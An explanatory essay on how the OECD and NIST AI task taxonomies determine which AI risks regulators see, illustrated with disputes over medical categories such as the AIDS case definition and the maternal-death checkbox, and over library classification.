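# How regulatory task taxonomies decide which AI risks become visible

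## What is a task taxonomy, and how can it make a risk visible?

A task taxonomy sorts artificial intelligence (AI) systems by what they do or by what people use them for. Governments and standards bodies write these taxonomies because the term "AI" covers products as different as a virtual assistant, a self-driving car and a program that picks videos for children, and no single rule suits them all. Laws and registers can then refer to the categories, and a system's category often determines whether anybody has to register it, test it or report its failures. A risk becomes visible to regulators when an official category leads people to count it, test for it, register it or report it.

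In its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2022) uses the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model on which other firms could build their own products. A creative-writing program built on GPT-3 calls for different treatment from one that answers medical questions. Suppose a health ministry keeps a register of AI systems that give medical advice. The register would include the medical program but not the writing program, although both run on the same model and a user could ask the writing program about chest pain. If the ministry instead registered every system that converses with people, the register would include both programs and many others, but the ministry could no longer tell from it which ones patients rely on.

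The example depends on distinctions that everyday speech blurs. A model is the component that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the whole product, including the model, the interface and any machinery that acts on the outputs. A task is the function a system performs, such as recognising a face, while a use is the purpose and setting in which someone applies it. The same task can carry different risks in different uses. Facial recognition is an effective way to secure a phone, as the OECD observes on its website, but it can infringe human rights in other settings.

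Regulators often use an enumerated list, a closed set of named categories that excludes anything not named. The list of high-risk uses in the European Union's AI Act is one example. Other schemes add a residual category for whatever fits nowhere else, with a label such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified".

A category helps make a risk visible only when a law or an agency attaches a duty to it and the people who carry out that duty produce a record. Officials who read the record can then act on it. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, describes an example from American public health. Couples had to take a syphilis test before they could marry. The state did not forbid people who tested positive from marrying, but their results went into public health records and they became targets for intervention. People with syphilis who never applied to marry did not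 appear in those records.

The same gap can mislead an AI regulator. If a system belongs to no category that carries a duty, nobody has to file anything about it. An official who searches the files finds no incidents, but cannot tell whether that is because the system has caused no harm or because nobody had to report any.

The OECD framework supplies categories for the start of the chain but imposes no duties itself. It was meant to support the inventories of algorithms that several jurisdictions were building and a common format for reporting AI incidents. In 2022, two British health bodies, the medicines regulator MHRA and the assessment institute NICE, were adapting it to help sort the technologies they were asked to assess.

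### Seven tasks and a line marked "Other"

The framework has what librarians would call a faceted design, describing a system on five dimensions at once: the people it affects, its economic setting, its data, its model, and its task and output. The task has seven named categories, plus a line marked "Other" where the user describes the task in words. The seven don't include content generation or autonomous systems, which the OECD treats as composites of several tasks. Every category comes with a note on why it matters for policy, so an official who chooses a category also gets a set of concerns to consider.

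| Category | What the system does | Policy concerns attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Sorts images, speech, text or other data into classes | Unrepresentative data; human rights where it identifies people |
| Event detection | Connects data points to find patterns and anomalies | Monitoring of individuals |
| Forecasting | Predicts outcomes from past behaviour | Whether a human should stay in the loop |
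| Personalisation | Builds a profile of a person and adapts to it | Self-determination, disinformation, echo chambers |
| Interaction support | Interprets and creates content for exchanges with people | Privacy; disclosure that the user is talking to a chatbot; jobs |
| Goal-driven optimisation | Finds the best solution for a given goal | Drift from intended behaviour when the goal is badly specified |
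| Reasoning with knowledge structures | Infers new outcomes through modelling and simulation | Benefits for growth and well-being; no risk named |
| Content generation (composite) | Combines forecasting and recognition to produce new text, images or audio | Confusion with real content; intellectual property |
| Autonomous systems (composite) | Combine tasks such as recognition and optimisation, then act | Human safety, accountability |

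In June 2021 the OECD tested a preliminary version of the framework in an online survey. It asked people to classify one of seven sample systems: a credit-scoring tool, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, a shopping recommender, a voice assistant, software that finds icebergs in satellite images, a predictor of drug interactions, and a tool that rates the quality of face photographs. A total of 151 respondents finished the exercise, and another 18 classified a system of their own choice. About 700 more gave partial answers. Responses were spread unevenly across the systems, with 51 people classifying the recommender and only 7 the iceberg software.

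Agreement varied by criterion. It averaged 78% on which tasks a system performs, one of the higher results. Respondents agreed most on whether the data could identify a person (85%) and least on whether the data were good enough for the purpose (52%). Agreement on the system's level of autonomy was 56%.

The 78% probably overstates how consistently people applied the task list. For a criterion made up of several questions, the score is the average agreement across them, and the published bands for the task criterion fit a format in which people answered yes or no for each of the seven tasks. On a yes-or-no question, the majority share is always at least 50%. Some of the agreement must also have come from tasks that were easy to rule out, such as personalisation for the iceberg software.

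Respondents agreed more on narrow applications than on general ones such as the voice assistant, and the OECD concluded that the framework suits specific applications better than generic systems. None of the seven samples was a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, so there is no agreement figure for anything like GPT-3. Where survey answers were inconsistent, the OECD marked the criterion on the form as one to complete only if objective and consistent information is available. The criterion for composite systems carries this mark, so a user may reasonably leave blank the part of the form that covers content generation and autonomous systems. The autonomy criterion does not carry the mark, even though its agreement figure was 56%.

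The OECD's own experts classified GPT-3, as applied to creative writing, under four tasks: reasoning with knowledge structures, interaction support, recognition and personalisation. This is hard to reconcile with the framework's definitions. A creative-writing program surely generates content, which combines forecasting with recognition, yet the experts left out forecasting. They included reasoning with knowledge structures, the one task with no risk attached. The framework defines that task as causal reasoning with techniques beyond machine learning, but the experts described GPT-3's model as statistical and driven by data.

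The experts' answer to a related question, about AlphaGo Zero's core application area, was no better. They entered "human language technologies and/or computer vision", to be confirmed, although the list also offered automation and optimisation. These specialists had helped to write the categories, so a civil servant classifying an unfamiliar product is unlikely to do better.

### Sixteen activities and no "Other"

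The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second scheme two years later. In *AI Use Taxonomy*, Theofanos, Choong and Jensen (2024) start from the human user's goal. Following an international usability standard, they define a task as a set of activities that somebody undertakes to reach a goal, and they hold that neither the person nor the AI system performs a task alone. The OECD's "task" is therefore roughly NIST's "activity", so two officials could each report the "task" of the same system and mean different things.

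The taxonomy has 16 activities: content creation, content synthesis, decision making, detection, digital assistance, discovery, image analysis, information retrieval, monitoring, performance improvement, personalization, prediction, process automation, recommendation, robotic automation and vehicular automation. It has no catch-all category. Because the activities do not depend on a technique, such as neural networks, or on a domain, such as medicine, Theofanos and colleagues expect the taxonomy to remain robust as the technology advances and moves into new fields.

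This argument has some merit, because a scheme with a category for each technique would become outdated as techniques changed, whereas people will want forecasts whatever method produces them. But independence from technique does not help when a new system does something nobody had listed, or does ten of the listed things at once. The independence is also incomplete, since image analysis depends on a type of data and vehicular automation on a field of application. Theofanos and colleagues concede that the robotic and vehicular categories are at a different level of abstraction from the rest.

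The evidence for the list also comes from existing uses of AI. Its makers drew the first version from common uses in industry, then checked it against NIST's catalogue of its own AI projects and against lists of projects across the federal government. This check can show that the list covers what existed in 2024, but not that it will cover later uses. Theofanos and colleagues ask for further research to test whether the list is as robust as they predict. The *AI Use Case Library*, a collection of projects by nonprofit organisations, nonetheless sorts its entries by NIST's categories.

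The OECD wrote that its task categories should be reviewed regularly, and NIST called its taxonomy a living document. In August 2026, the OECD's website still presented the 2022 framework, and NIST's catalogue still listed the 2024 edition by Theofanos and colleagues. The next publication in the same NIST series is a framework for evaluating AI systems, on which NIST invited comments until October 6, 2026.

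### Where would a coding agent go?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools, with limited human supervision. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a shop's payment software. The agent reads the code, finds the bug, writes a fix, runs the tests, revises the fix until they pass, and then installs it on the live server.

Several of the OECD's categories fit this case. Event detection fits because its examples include flagging human mistakes, and goal-driven optimisation fits because its examples include iterative problem-solving. Interaction support seems to fit because the programmer gives instructions in conversation, and reasoning with knowledge structures includes planning among its examples. Of the composite categories, content generation applies if program code counts as text. Autonomous systems applies if changing a live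 server counts as acting in the real world, though its description was written mainly for robots and vehicles.

A conscientious user would tick all of these. The framework allows this, and the experts came close to doing it for a system that runs a factory, answering "all" and then listing six of the seven tasks. But if users tick nearly every box for every capable system, the register no longer distinguishes one system from another.

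If the register asks for one main category, the choice has consequences that nothing in the definitions justifies. Filing the agent under content generation raises questions about deception and copyright. Filing it under goal-driven optimisation raises the question of what happens when passing the tests turns out to be a poor measure of whether the software works. Safety and accountability come up only if the agent is filed as an autonomous system, though they are presumably what the shop would care about if its payments stopped.

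Autonomy is a separate entry on the form, and it can become outdated. On the OECD's scale, a system has low autonomy if it acts only once a human agrees, medium if it acts unless a human objects, and high if it acts without human involvement. If a coding agent has a setting for how often it stops to ask permission, a user can move it from low to high autonomy after the provider has filed the entry.

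Several categories in NIST's scheme could fit. Content creation seems the most obvious, since its definition mentions software code, but digital assistance fits about as well because it covers carrying out requested tasks conversationally. Detection, decision making and process automation arguably fit too. Theofanos and colleagues let an evaluator focus on the primary activity or study the whole combination, depending on the purpose, but they give no rule for telling a primary activity from an ancillary one.

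This matters because each activity requires its own measurements. An evaluator who picks content creation will test the quality of the code. One who picks decision making will look at which commands the agent chooses to run, and so is more likely to notice if an agent that writes excellent code also deletes a customer database. An evaluator could in principle measure every activity and combine the scores, but Theofanos and colleagues call the method for doing so non-trivial and leave it to future research.

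### What the categories leave out

Difficulties of this kind are much older than AI. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied how institutions classified diseases, nursing work and, under apartheid, race. They argue that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this unavoidable and not bad in itself, but they call it an ethical choice and therefore dangerous. Their examples include the standardised tests schools use to classify students, which reward some kinds of knowledge and make others invisible.

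Stated this generally, the thesis is nearly true by definition, because any way of grouping things ignores other ways. It is still useful as a reminder to check whose view a list reflects. The OECD's seven tasks draw on "The Seven Patterns of AI", a 2019 scheme by the analyst firm Cognilytica, whose managing partner sat on the OECD's expert group. The group added, removed and modified tasks. NIST started from common uses in industry. Both lists describe AI much as the people who build and buy it would. Someone denied a loan by a credit-scoring system might prefer to sort systems by whether a person can challenge the result. The OECD framework covers this in its dimension on people, but a register that used only the task list would omit it.

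How a scheme handles leftover items also matters. Star examined the occupational classification of Australia and New Zealand, which had 77 categories for jobs "not elsewhere classified". An occupation went into one of these when too few people held it. She pointed out that this rule makes "Prime Minister" an insignificant residual, and that a similar rule for diseases would do the same to rare cases of bubonic plague. A register of AI systems that added a category only once enough products had accumulated would likewise treat any rare and dangerous capability as an insignificant residual.

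A residual category also mixes unrelated cases. Star notes that people tick "none of the above" on a survey for many reasons, including shame or because nobody has yet discovered what they have. A company might enter "Other" because its product is new, or because the person filling in the form did not understand the options. Anomalies tend to stay in the residual category until they accumulate and someone notices them systematically. The "please describe" prompt on the OECD's form could help with this if someone reads the descriptions.

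A taxonomy with no "other" category can still have cases that don't fit. Star and Bowker (2007), in *Enacting silence*, define residual categories as those that a given classification system cannot formally represent, and by that definition NIST's scheme can have them too. An AI system that fits none of the 16 activities will either go unclassified or be classified under the closest one, where nobody can count it as a misfit.

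The designers of a classification scheme may choose to leave some work invisible. The Nursing Interventions Classification is a catalogue that began with some 336 things nurses do. Nurses stood to gain legitimacy from an official record of their work, but a fully detailed record would also have made them easier to watch. Bowker, Star and Spasser (2001), in *Classifying Nursing Work*, report that the designers specified the interventions but deliberately left the smaller activities within each one undefined, to protect local autonomy.

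Star gives a harsher example from Hawai'i, where for decades health officials used a network of informers to find people with leprosy. They arrested suspects on very doubtful evidence, chained some of them and sent them to an isolated colony on the island of Moloka'i. Records about AI systems carry a milder form of this risk because they are often records about people too. For example, a log of every command a coding agent runs for a programmer also records the programmer's working day.

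## What do disputes over medical classification show?

Figures from before and after a change in medical categories are available for some disputes, and they help separate effects that look alike in an official table. A new category can reveal harm that nobody was counting. It can also create apparent harm by counting cases that are not real or by making a steady problem look like a growing one. A category can also label something harmless as harmful.

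Most of the world's health statistics are based on the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). A doctor writes the cause of death on a certificate, a coder translates it into an ICD code, and the government counts the codes. Hospitals use versions of the same codes for patient records and bills. *How things (actor-net)work* (Bowker and Star, 2002) points out that the tenth revision describes itself as a "statistical" classification, meaning that it covers diseases that matter statistically rather than every disease. It sorts diseases by at least four overlapping principles. Some entries are compromises, such as the categories for non-Hodgkin's lymphomas, a group of cancers that several rival schemes had divided differently.

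The American Psychiatric Association publishes the corresponding manual for psychiatry, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). It sets out the criteria for each diagnosis, and clinicians, researchers and American insurers use it. Bowker and Star cite the anthropologist Allan Young's observation that psychiatrists increasingly use the manual's language with each other and with their accounting departments, while often doubting its categories. A diagnosis on a bill is therefore weak evidence of what the psychiatrist thinks.

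### Which illnesses count as AIDS?

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that attacks the immune system. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) wrote its first definition of an AIDS case in 1982 so that health departments could count the new disease. The definition drew largely on illnesses seen in men who had sex with men, who made up over 90% of the first 159 documented cases, according to *The CDC's Case Definition of AIDS* (1992), a study by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment. By 1987 the definition had grown into a list of 23 conditions, including a rare form of pneumonia and a cancer called Kaposi's sarcoma. People with HIV generally counted as AIDS cases only if they had a listed condition, even if another illness made them just as sick.

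The CDC's list of illnesses that defined AIDS soon affected disability benefits as well as case counts. From 1983, the Social Security Administration almost always approved disability benefits for people who met the CDC's definition. Critics said this shut out many women and people who injected drugs, because the list omitted illnesses that HIV often caused in them. For women, these included pelvic inflammatory disease (an infection of the reproductive organs), persistent vaginal yeast infections and cervical dysplasia (abnormal cell growth that can precede cancer). For people who injected drugs, they included tuberculosis of the lungs and bacterial pneumonia.

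In October 1990 the lawyer Terry McGovern sued the government on behalf of people the agency had turned down for benefits. Protesters in Washington that day carried signs reading "Women Don't Get AIDS. They Just Die From It". *Litigating Risk*, a history sympathetic to the campaign, describes one of the rejected applicants, a 23-year-old with HIV, worsening pelvic inflammatory disease, weight loss and shortness of breath. The agency rejected her application twice, and again after a hearing. The agency denied that it reserved benefits for people on the CDC's list, and OTA found that some applicants with HIV but without an AIDS diagnosis did receive them. It remained unclear why the agency had refused other seriously ill applicants.

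The CDC did not want to add the illnesses. Pelvic inflammatory disease and yeast infections are common in women without HIV, so an HIV-positive woman could have one while her immune system was still fairly strong. Counting her as an AIDS case would be a false positive. Activists replied that a narrow list produced false negatives, and that the CDC had not waited for years of studies before writing a definition around gay men.

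The activists were right that the evidence for the first definition was thin, but the CDC had a reasonable answer. The listed illnesses rarely occur in people with healthy immune systems, so even a few cases are informative. A common illness is much less informative until someone has compared women with and without HIV. Hardly anyone had done those studies, which was one of the activists' complaints.

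In November 1991 the CDC proposed getting around the problem by counting anyone with HIV whose blood contained fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microlitre, whatever illness they had. CD4 cells are the immune cells that HIV attacks, so a low count indicates severe damage to the immune system. Women's advocates objected that doctors ordered CD4 tests only when they already knew or suspected that a patient had HIV. The test also cost patients an average of $150, which many of the people missing from the statistics could not afford. The advocates kept pressing the CDC to list specific illnesses, but the only women's condition they still asked for was invasive cervical cancer, for which the evidence was strongest.

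The definition that took effect on January 1, 1993 combined the two approaches. It added the blood count, tuberculosis of the lungs, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer, but not cervical dysplasia. Castro, Ward and colleagues explain in *1993 Revised Classification System for HIV Infection and Expanded Surveillance Case Definition* that dysplasia is common, often does not progress to cancer and can be hard to diagnose, whereas a diagnosis of invasive cancer is generally unequivocal.

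Reported AIDS cases among adults and adolescents rose by 111% in a year, well above the 75% increase the CDC had projected. The counts below come from the CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults*.

| | Cases reported in 1992 | 1993, under the old criteria | 1993, under the added criteria | 1993 total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6,571 | 7,242 | 9,272 | 16,514 | 151% |
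| Men | 42,445 | 40,826 | 46,160 | 86,986 | 105% |
| All | 49,016 | 48,068 | 55,432 | 103,500 | 111% |

Women's cases rose much faster than men's, but the illnesses the critics had fought to add contributed little. About 90% of the cases under the added criteria qualified on the blood count alone, and only 151 involved invasive cervical cancer. Women's share of reported cases rose from 13% in 1992 to 16% in 1993, but it was already 15% in 1993 among cases that met the old criteria. Much of the shift towards women would therefore probably have happened anyway, because the epidemic among them was growing. CDC warns that the comparison is imprecise, because a clinic that could report a patient on a blood count had less reason to record a listed illness too.

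The expansion revealed much hidden illness. It added more than 9,000 women to the count in one year and identified people earlier. Of those reported under the added criteria, 88% were still alive at the time of the report, compared with 66% of those reported under the old ones.

Many of the 1993 reports concerned people whose condition dated from earlier years and who now qualified for the first time, so the reports did not show that the epidemic had doubled. To recover the trend, CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* estimated when each person reported only on a blood count would develop an AIDS-defining illness, typically about 19 months later. On that basis, new cases of such illness rose 3%, from about 60,000 in 1992 to 62,000 in 1993. They rose 23% among people infected through heterosexual contact and fell slightly among gay and bisexual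 men. Anyone who looked only at the headline figure would have badly overestimated the growth and missed where it was happening.

Adding a category to a register of AI systems would probably cause a similar jump in the first year, as companies registered products already on the market. Officials would need a way to tell that backlog from new growth.

The dispute over benefits ended differently from the dispute over counting. Castro and colleagues wrote that the CDC had not developed its definition to decide who should receive disability payments, and the CDC had repeatedly asked the Social Security Administration to stop using it that way. In December 1991 the Social Security Administration proposed its own list of HIV-related conditions. The final version in 1993 included pelvic inflammatory disease, which the CDC had left out. This seems the right outcome, because one list was unlikely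 to serve both purposes well. A definition for tracking an epidemic has to stay simple and fairly stable, while a test for benefits has to be fair to each sick person.

### A box on the death certificate

The international definition of a maternal death is a death during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy brought about or made worse, excluding accidents. Studies from before 2000 suggested that American statistics omitted many such deaths because doctors often did not mention the pregnancy on the death certificate. In 2003, a new standard certificate added checkboxes for whether a woman had been pregnant when she died or in the preceding year. States adopted it at different times, the last in 2017.

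The staggered adoption made the national figures very misleading. Suppose that mothers die at a constant rate in every state, but each state's recorded rate jumps when it starts using the new form. As more states switch, the recorded national rate climbs year after year, although childbirth has not become more dangerous.

In *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends*, Rossen, Womack and colleagues (2020) measured the jump by comparing each state's maternal mortality rate just before and just after it adopted the checkbox. On average, the checkbox raised the recorded rate by 9.6 deaths per 100,000 live births. They then used a statistical model to estimate what the national rate would have been if no state had ever used the checkbox, and if every state had used it throughout.

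| Maternal deaths per 100,000 live births | 1999 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate if no state had the checkbox | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| Estimate if every state had the checkbox | 21.2 | 23.5 |

The recorded rate in 2017 was 21.6, which is 11.3 higher than the no-checkbox estimate of 10.3 for 1999. Without the checkbox, the rate would have risen by only 2.5, so by this rough calculation the checkbox accounts for nearly four-fifths of the apparent increase. The remaining rise was not statistically significant after the model adjusted for changes in mothers' age, ethnicity and state. Earlier studies, which covered different years and groups of states, put the checkbox's share at between 31% and 90%.

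Many of the extra deaths were real maternal deaths that the old form would have missed, but others were errors, and these fell very unevenly across age groups. The box raised the recorded rate by about 4 to 6 deaths per 100,000 births among women aged 15 to 34, depending on the age group, and by 145 among women aged 40 and over. A review of 147 Texas deaths found no evidence of a recent pregnancy in about half of those with an obstetric code.

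Simple arithmetic explains most of the difference between age groups. If a fraction *e* of all women's death certificates carries a wrong tick, then the false maternal death rate is

*e* × (women's deaths ÷ live births).

Suppose one death certificate in 200 wrongly indicates a maternal death. If 10,000 women in their forties die in a year, and women of that age have 100,000 babies, the errors add 50 false maternal deaths per 100,000 births. If 5,000 women in their twenties die, and women of that age have a million babies, the same error rate adds only 2.5. An error too rare to notice on individual forms can therefore greatly distort the maternal death rate in groups with many deaths and few births. Contemporary OB/GYN (2024) reports that the data included hundreds of people aged 70 or older whom certifiers had marked as pregnant.

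To correct for both kinds of mistake, Rossen and colleagues multiply the recorded deaths by the proportion that are genuine, then divide by the proportion of all genuine deaths that the system catches. In one illustration, they assume that the old certificate caught 60% of maternal deaths and that 10% of those it recorded were false. For the new certificate they assume 80% and 35%. The two estimates for 2017 then become:

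- without the checkbox, 12.8 × 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 19.2
- with the checkbox, 23.5 × 0.65 ÷ 0.80 = 19.1

The agreement is weak evidence, because other values within the published range would give different answers. Still, it shows how both certificates could be wrong about the same underlying rate. On these assumptions, the old certificate understated the rate by about a third, and the new one overstated it by about a fifth.

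The box also took deaths out of other categories. When states introduced it, the share of deaths among women aged 15 to 44 attributed on certificates to injury, suicide, homicide, overdose or an unknown cause fell by about half a percentage point. Among girls under 10 and women aged 55 to 59, whose cause-of-death codes do not depend on the box, the share rose slightly. This suggests that a small number of deaths from accidents and similar causes were recorded as maternal deaths. Similarly, if accident forms had a box for AI involvement, people could tick it for some crashes that had little to do with the software, which would lower the count of ordinary crashes.

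The National Center for Health Statistics later recommended restricting use of the checkbox to reduce the errors. Contemporary OB/GYN notes that the reported rate still rose between 2018 and 2021. Researchers again had to work out how much of the rise was real.

### Deaths without a useful cause

A death can be counted in the right broad category without health officials learning much about its cause. The pregnancy checkbox recorded that a woman had been pregnant, but not what killed her. Rossen and colleagues found that the box added 5.6 deaths per 100,000 births in three vague codes, such as "other specified pregnancy-related conditions", which was more than half of the total increase. Death rates for groups of specific causes, such as high blood pressure disorders and complications of labour, each rose by less than 0.5.

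Vague codes make it harder to decide how to spend money, because nobody can design a programme against "other specified conditions" the way a hospital can prepare for dangerous blood pressure or a difficult labour. Between 1999 and 2017, the estimated death rates for several specific causes fell while the rate for the vague codes rose. An official who saw only the total could conclude that care was failing for every kind of complication, when deaths from some of the best-understood ones were becoming rarer.

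The ICD has a wider residual category for deaths from unknown or ill-defined causes, which coders use when the death certificate contains nothing more specific. These deaths count towards the national total but not towards any particular disease. Because some kinds of death are much easier to identify than others, the unassigned deaths don't come evenly from every disease, and leaving them out can change the ranking of causes.

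Suppose that in one region 400 people die of heart disease and 200 in road crashes. The police attend every crash, so all 200 deaths receive a precise code. Many of the heart patients die at home, with no doctor who knows their history, and 250 of their certificates list only "old age" or "sudden death". The official table will show 150 deaths from heart disease and 200 from crashes. A minister who funds the leading cause of death first will spend the money on roads. If doctors later write better certificates, deaths from heart disease will seem to rise, although no more people are dying of it.

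Researchers who estimate the global burden of disease try to correct this by reassigning deaths with vague recorded causes to more probable causes, using what they know about similar people whose causes of death are clear. This is better than accepting the table as it is, but it makes the ranking depend on the researchers' assumptions. It also works worst in places with the poorest records, which often need the information most.

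### Removing a disorder from the list

In the cases so far, the harm was real even where the count was wrong. The DSM made a different kind of mistake when it listed homosexuality, which is not an illness, as a mental disorder. The diagnosis gave official support to employers and courts that treated gay people as unfit, and to doctors who tried to "cure" them.

Gay activists began to disrupt the American Psychiatric Association's meetings in 1970, and some psychiatrists argued their case from within. Bowker and Star credit the change to "direct and vigorous lobbying" by gay and lesbian advocates. Lobbying was necessary, but the campaigners also had evidence. Much of the older psychiatric literature described gay people who had sought psychiatric help or been sent for it by a court, and people in treatment tend to be troubled whatever their sexuality. In the 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker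 gave the same personality tests to gay men who were not in treatment and to a matched group of heterosexual men. Experts who examined the results could not tell which men were gay.

Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the change, also made a conceptual argument. He proposed that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's ability to function. Many gay people were content and functioned well, so homosexuality itself did not qualify. The association's board accepted this in December 1973 and replaced the old diagnosis with a narrower one, "sexual orientation disturbance", for people troubled by their orientation. Opponents forced a vote of the full membership in 1974, and a majority of those who voted upheld the board's decision.

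Whether a trait counts as a disorder depends partly on what "disorder" means and which outcomes people regard as bad, and no experiment can answer that alone. Critics who mocked the idea of settling a medical question by ballot would have had a point if the question had been whether a virus causes a disease. But the earlier decision to list homosexuality as a disorder had been the same sort of judgement as the vote, which mainly made that judgement easier to see.

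The immediate effect was that large numbers of people no longer had a mental disorder on paper, although their health had not changed. Any fall in the number of diagnoses came from correcting the definition, not from curing patients. The reverse happened with AIDS, where people who were already very ill gained a diagnosis. Yet both original definitions were flawed in a similar way, because they were generalised from the people who happened to be seen first, gay men in one case and psychiatric patients in the other.

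It is not always clear whether a label will help or hurt the people it describes. Bowker and Star recall that feminists of the same era were split over whether to include premenstrual syndrome and postpartum depression in the DSM. An official diagnosis could help people take a woman's suffering seriously, but it could also encourage them to treat ordinary female biology as a mental illness. Removing homosexuality was plainly right because the category was mistaken, but leaving out postpartum depression would have had drawbacks of its own.

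### When money depends on the code

Even a well-designed category becomes less reliable when someone gains from using it. A metropolitan area could qualify for emergency federal funds once it had 2,000 documented AIDS cases, and states shared other funds in proportion to their reported cases. OTA warned in 1992 that places that were good at finding cases under the new definition could receive more than their share. CDC reported that the added criteria supplied 71% of Colorado's cases in 1993 but only 35% of North Carolina's. The gap shows how much a state's total could depend on how fully it used the new rules, though it does not prove that either state received the wrong amount, since their epidemics and access to testing may have differed.

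This can happen without anyone falsifying anything, because a health department with more staff finds more of the real cases. Hospital billing creates a stronger temptation because the hospital that chooses the code also receives the money.

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals a fixed amount for each stay, depending on the patient's diagnostic group. A patient with pneumonia might belong to a group for simple pneumonia or to a better-paid one for more serious lung infections. The choice depends on details such as which bacterium the doctor thinks is responsible, and the doctor often cannot be sure. Upcoding means putting a patient in a better-paid group than the facts justify.

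*Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (Silverman and Skinner, 2004) examined how hospitals coded such patients from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. The share coded into the best-paid group rose at every kind of hospital, but it rose more at for-profit hospitals than at not-for-profit ones, and most at hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership during the period.

Billed diagnoses of serious lung infections rose fastest at hospitals that were changing owners, more plausibly because the new owners paid closer attention to revenue than because patients there were getting sicker faster. Some of the increase may have been legitimate, since a hospital that had kept careless records could earn more by describing its patients accurately. To distinguish better record-keeping from exaggeration, someone has to check the patients' charts as well as the billing codes. Either way, anyone who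 used the billing data to track these infections would have seen an increase that came at least partly from changes in how hospitals recorded them.

A hospital earns more by choosing the more serious category, but an AI company usually has an incentive to choose the lighter one, because a high-risk classification brings extra testing and paperwork. If companies classify their own products, regulators should expect them to choose the lighter category whenever the definition is ambiguous. The resulting statistics would make risky uses look rarer than they are, even if no company lied outright.

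## What do disputes over library classification show?

The Library of Congress, whose subject headings thousands of other libraries use, publishes its reasons for refusing a proposed heading, so outsiders can judge whether those reasons are sound. Disputes over medical categories often lack this kind of evidence, although they have higher stakes because they can affect whether someone receives a disability benefit.

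Libraries sort books by class number and by subject heading. The class number sets a book's place on the shelf. A printed book can stand in only one place, so it gets only one number, and a bad number puts it among unrelated books. A subject heading is a standard phrase under which readers can find the book in the catalogue. A book can have several headings, so headings can group books that are shelved far apart. A bad heading keeps people who search in ordinary words from finding the book, and may also insult them.

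*Browsing through Bias* (Howard and Knowlton, 2018) points out that African American studies and LGBTQIA studies draw on many disciplines, so a researcher who browses the shelves has to look in numerous places. Subject headings could bring these scattered works together, but they contain biased language. A register of AI systems that asks for one main category has the same limits as a shelf, where each book has one place. Allowing several categories makes the register work more like a catalogue, which can list a book under several headings.

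### Seventy numbers for Christianity

The American librarian Melvil Dewey published the first edition of the Dewey Decimal Classification in 1876. Its ten main classes each have ten divisions, and each division has ten sections. Religion occupies the numbers 200 to 299.

| Numbers | Subject |
|---|---|
| 200–219 | Religion in general, including its philosophy |
| 220–229 | The Bible |
| 230–289 | Christianity |
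| 290–299 | All other religions |

The Bible and Christianity have 70 of the hundred numbers for religion in the Dewey Decimal Classification, and all other religions share ten. Judaism has 296 and Islam 297, while Hinduism and Buddhism share 294 with other religions that began in India. The last number, 299, is a residual category that includes Confucianism, Taoism and Shinto.

This crowding is a limited problem because cataloguers can add as many digits as they like after the decimal point. The Bible is at 220 and the Qur'an at 297.122, and both numbers are precise. Shortening the numbers affects the two books differently. A small library that kept only the first three digits would still separate the Bible from church history, but it would put the Qur'an, lives of Muhammad and guides to Islamic worship together at 297. A regulator's annual report could lose detail in the same way if it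 gave totals only for the top level of a scheme, even if officials had carefully recorded the levels below.

Dewey developed the scheme at Amherst, a Massachusetts college with a strong Christian tradition, and its proportions presumably suited the college's collection. They were a much worse fit for the libraries in other countries that later adopted the scheme. Dewey's editors now offer optional arrangements that give other religions more room, and they have sometimes rebuilt whole classes. But a library that adopts a new arrangement has to renumber its books.

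### What happened to Berman's 225 headings?

The Library of Congress published its first list of subject headings in 1909. In 1951 David Haykin, who ran its subject cataloguing, stated the principle behind them, which was that a heading should be the term a reader would look under. The choice of term therefore depends on which reader the cataloguer has in mind. The librarian Joan Marshall argued in 1977 that the Library had assumed an American or Western European reader who was white, male, Christian and heterosexual. One result was that a religious heading that didn't name a religion usually meant the Christian version.

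*Prejudices and Antipathies* (1971), by Sanford Berman, is the best-known attack on the headings. Berman, who later became head cataloguer of Hennepin County Library in Minnesota, objected to some individual phrases. He wrote that "Jewish question" "richly merits deletion" (quoted in Durusau's *Contra Berman*, 2010), and he wanted "Islam" in place of "Mohammedanism". He also objected to the structure of the list. The heading "Intelligence levels" had subdivisions for only five groups: Chinese, Javanese, Jews, "Negroes" and the Shilluk people of what is now South Sudan. A cross-reference connected "Gipsies" to "Rogues and vagabonds".

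Some reviewers replied that biased headings merely reflected biased books. This is partly right, because a historian of racism needs to find racist books and may search for the phrases used in them. But a cross-reference can lead from the old phrase to a better heading. Berman went too far when he asked the Library to drop "Yellow peril" even as a cross-reference. Librarians also objected on practical grounds, because somebody had to alter the cards in a card catalogue by hand.

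Knowlton (2005), in *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies*, compared Berman's proposals with the headings in use in July 2003. Of the 225 headings Berman wanted to change, the Library had changed 88 (39%) almost exactly as he suggested and 54 (24%) in ways that partly reflected his suggestions. It had left 80 (36%) unchanged. These figures account for only 222 of the 225 headings. Berman had guessed that the Library had adopted no more than half.

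Knowlton was rather generous in counting 88 items as changed, since they include "Jewish criminals", which remained in the list. Berman had asked the Library either to abandon such headings or to add others beside them, and it added "Catholic criminals", "Irish American criminals" and several more, though not "White criminals". However, the Library did address at least some of the 80 items counted as unchanged. For example, Berman had wanted subdivisions under "Woman" to match those under "Man", and the Library dealt with the problem by using "Human beings" for people in general.

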